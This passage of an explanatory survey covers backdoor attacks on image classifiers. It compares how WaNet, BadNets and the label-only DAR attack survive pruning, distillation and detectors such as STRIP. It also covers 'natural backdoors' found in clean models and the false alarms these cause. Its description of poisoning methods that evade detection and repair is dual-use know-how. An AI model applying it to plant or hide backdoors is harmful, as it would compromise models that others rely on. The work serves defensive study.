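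Lee and colleagues also give a likely reason for WaNet's weakness. They found the four channels that contributed most to the target label on triggered images, then measured how much those channels contributed on 20,000 clean images. Compared with ordinary channels, WaNet's four ranked at the 0.6th percentile, while those of BadNets and the blended pattern ranked at about the 20th. The WaNet backdoor thus relied on channels that contribute very little on clean images, as fine-pruning assumes. This counts against Nguyen and Tran's suggestion that WaNet has no dedicated backdoor neurons.

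Detection was less successful. STRIP blocked 5.7% of clean images, yet the WaNet attack still succeeded 79.9% of the time. With spectral signatures, it succeeded 92.3% of the time. These results mostly support WaNet's claim to stealth against the two detectors. But the plain BadNets patch did about as well, succeeding 95.0% of the time against STRIP and 83.3% against spectral signatures, even though STRIP had caught every patched CIFAR-10 image in its original test. The warp alone therefore can't explain why the detectors failed on ImageNet.

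Lee and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first on clean images, a process called knowledge distillation. All four backdoors had success rates below 1% in the second network, because its training included no examples of how the first network responded to the trigger.

Their own attack, DAR, survived this process. Like the clean-image backdoors described earlier, it changes only the labels of training images. The attacker relabels photographs that already share a low-frequency pattern, a rough arrangement of light and colour, and later activates the backdoor by replacing the low frequencies of another image with that pattern. On ResNet50, the backdoor had a success rate of at least 99.8% after each of the five repairs and 96.7% after distillation. It was less robust on the smaller ResNet18, where fine-tuning cut the success rate to 3.0% but also cut clean accuracy from 68.2%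 to 54.7%.

Lee and colleagues had an incentive to make the older attacks look fragile, but their explanation is plausible. Clean images contain the pattern that DAR uses, so retraining on them does little to weaken the network's response to it. A backdoor triggered by a facial attribute or a common colour tone might be hard to remove for the same reason. This reason doesn't apply to WaNet, because ordinary photographs don't contain its particular warp.

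### Several triggers in one dataset

A dataset collected from the internet could contain triggers from several attackers. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, planted ten triggers in the same dataset, some identical in every image and others varying between images. At a total poisoning rate of 10%, most of the backdoors worked in the same model. At 0.2%, their success rates varied widely. A 0.2% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 is 100 images, or ten per trigger if divided equally.

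None of the four tested detectors correctly identified the target labels, and none of the four repair methods completely removed any of the ten backdoors. The detectors had some success when all triggers had the same target. One detector, Neural Cleanse, assumes that it is hard to force a model to predict most labels, but this can be false for a normally trained model that no one has attacked.

### Weaknesses in models that nobody attacked

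Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models and searched them for input changes that would work like a trigger. Forty of the models were image classifiers, 20 for ImageNet and 20 for CIFAR-10, and the others handled text or computer code. The researchers found 315 such weaknesses, which they call natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and a third scanner, DualTanh, found 65, all of them patches.

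They call a model vulnerable if it meets four conditions:

- It classifies ordinary images accurately.
- A transformation makes it give a chosen wrong label.
- The same transformation works on most images.
- A person would still give the transformed image its original label.

Nothing in this definition depends on how the weakness got there. The last condition is hard to test automatically, so the search limits the size of the change instead:

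minimise over θ: ℓ(f(T_θ(x)), t) + λk(d / β)ᵇ

Here θ is the set of numbers that define the transformation T, d is the distance between the original and the transformed image, β is the largest distance allowed, and λ, k and b are constants. With b = 10, for example, the penalty is a thousand times larger at d = β than at d = β/2. Tao and colleagues measured d in pixels or in feature space, depending on the kind of attack they were imitating. They accepted a trigger only if it changed the image no more than the corresponding published attack did.

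For local changes such as patches, T is a mask and a pattern, which may vary with the image. For changes to the whole image, one network turns the image into features, a small trainable layer alters them, and a second network turns the altered features back into an image.

The table covers the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. The researchers tried five or six target labels per model and reported the highest success rate, so the figures are for the most vulnerable label they tried, not a typical one.

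| Kind of trigger imitated | Average success rate | Range across models | Models above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.3% | 75.9–95.5% | 17 of 20 |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% | 61.3–99.9% | 14 of 20 |
| Hidden noise (ISSBA) | 95.5% | 73.5–99.6% | 19 of 20 |
| Photo filter | 68.0% | 29.5–94.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Sunrise style (DFST) | 89.8% | 74.1–98.1% | 17 of 20 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.5% | 18.9–46.4% | 0 of 20 |

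Clean models have counterparts to style and filter triggers, but mostly not to warps. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors of the WaNet type don't exist "in the wild", because such warping doesn't happen in the real world. Still, 31.5% is well above the 10% expected from guessing.

The total of 315 may be somewhat too high. One of the imitated attacks combines two pictures, and its natural version could replace half of each image with features of another class. That version worked 99.95% of the time, but a person might no longer think the result shows the original object.

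### How a weakness arises without an attacker

A network learns whatever helps it predict the labels, including accidental patterns in the dataset. Suppose that most training photographs of ships have a blue tint from the sea and sky. Blue then helps predict the label "ship", and the network may rely on it too much. Tinting a photograph of a frog slightly blue could make the network classify it as a ship, even though nobody poisoned the data.

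Tao and colleagues tested whether these accidental triggers come from the data. They built triggers on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time, but one that changed the whole image worked on only about half the images in three of the models. Since the models had different designs but the same training data, the dataset is the most likely common cause.

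The network's design and the training settings had smaller effects. Triggers usually transferred better between networks of the same family. Training on smaller batches lowered success rates by about 20%, but the triggers still worked on roughly half the images or more. Adversarial training did not reliably reduce success rates. A moderately robust ImageNet model cut the success rate of a feature-space trigger to 20%, but the search found a trigger that worked 60% of the time in a model trained against stronger attacks.

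### Why a working trigger doesn't prove an attack

A detector that used the style search above and flagged every model with a success rate over 80% would flag 17 of the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. Similarly, a high success rate in ABS, FeatureRE or UNICORN is evidence of an attack only if clean models rarely reach that rate under the same search.

Trigger size doesn't reliably distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. In one clean ImageNet model, Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9% of the image that made the model mislabel 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. The attacker's patch in a backdoored model they used for comparison covered 4.6%. A rule that treats smaller triggers as more suspicious would therefore rank the clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

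False alarms matter most when few models have backdoors. In one of its tests, FeatureRE found 18 of 20 WaNet models and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean ones. Suppose that a company scans 1,000 downloaded models, ten of which have a backdoor, and the detector performs equally well:

- backdoored models flagged: 10 × 90% = 9
- clean models flagged: 990 × 5% = 49.5

Only about 15% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain, because one error in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

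A clean model that a detector flags may still be unsafe, because anyone with a copy of the model and some sample images can search for the weakness the detector found and exploit it. A buyer may therefore have good reason to reject the model, but accusing the seller of planting a backdoor would be a mistake.

### Telling the two apart

A fixed threshold, like the one in the released ABS code, is reliable only if the defender has checked it on clean models similar to the suspect one. The table shows how much success rates vary between networks trained on the same data.

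A defender with trusted data could also train a second network on it. If the recovered transformation works on that network too, it probably exploits a feature of the data, as in the transfer experiment. An attack is more likely if the transformation works only on the suspect model. The suspect training set is unsuitable for this test because it could plant the same backdoor in the second network.

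Tao and colleagues cite Ex-Ray for its finding that natural backdoors cause many false alarms. This detector compares features instead. Suppose a recovered trigger makes a model classify frogs as trucks. If the trigger activates the features that normally distinguish trucks from frogs, it is probably a natural weakness. If it activates features that neither class normally has, somebody may have planted it. UNICORN's transplant test and FeatureRE's small mask are also meant to isolate such features.

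A trigger such as a smile or a common colour tone could defeat this comparison, because it is itself a natural feature. The same goes for DAR. A detector that discards every trigger made of ordinary features will raise fewer false alarms but miss these attacks.

Retraining might also help distinguish an attacker's trigger from a natural one. Tao and colleagues found that fine-pruning and two similar repairs hardly affected natural backdoors, whereas fine-tuning removed WaNet in both reruns. A trigger that stops working after brief retraining on clean images is therefore more likely to be an attacker's. A trigger that survives may still be an attacker's, since the blended pattern and DAR survived fine-tuning on ImageNet.

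STRIP has the opposite weakness and tends to miss natural triggers. It caught more than 80% of the images with natural patch-like triggers on only three of the 20 ImageNet models, and it failed on every model where the researchers had found a filter or style trigger. Blending an image with another picture mixes the trigger with that picture's ordinary features, so the predictions look as uncertain as they do for clean images.

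A defender can also reduce the weakness without working out where it came from. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on images with newly found feature-space triggers and their correct labels. The success rate of natural filter triggers fell from 47.6% to 0%, and that of sunrise-style triggers from 89.9% to 35.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.0%, but patches still worked 82.1% of the time. Retraining with patches instead cut the patches' success rate to 26.9% but left sunrise-style triggers at 73.3%, so a defender would need to train against both kinds.
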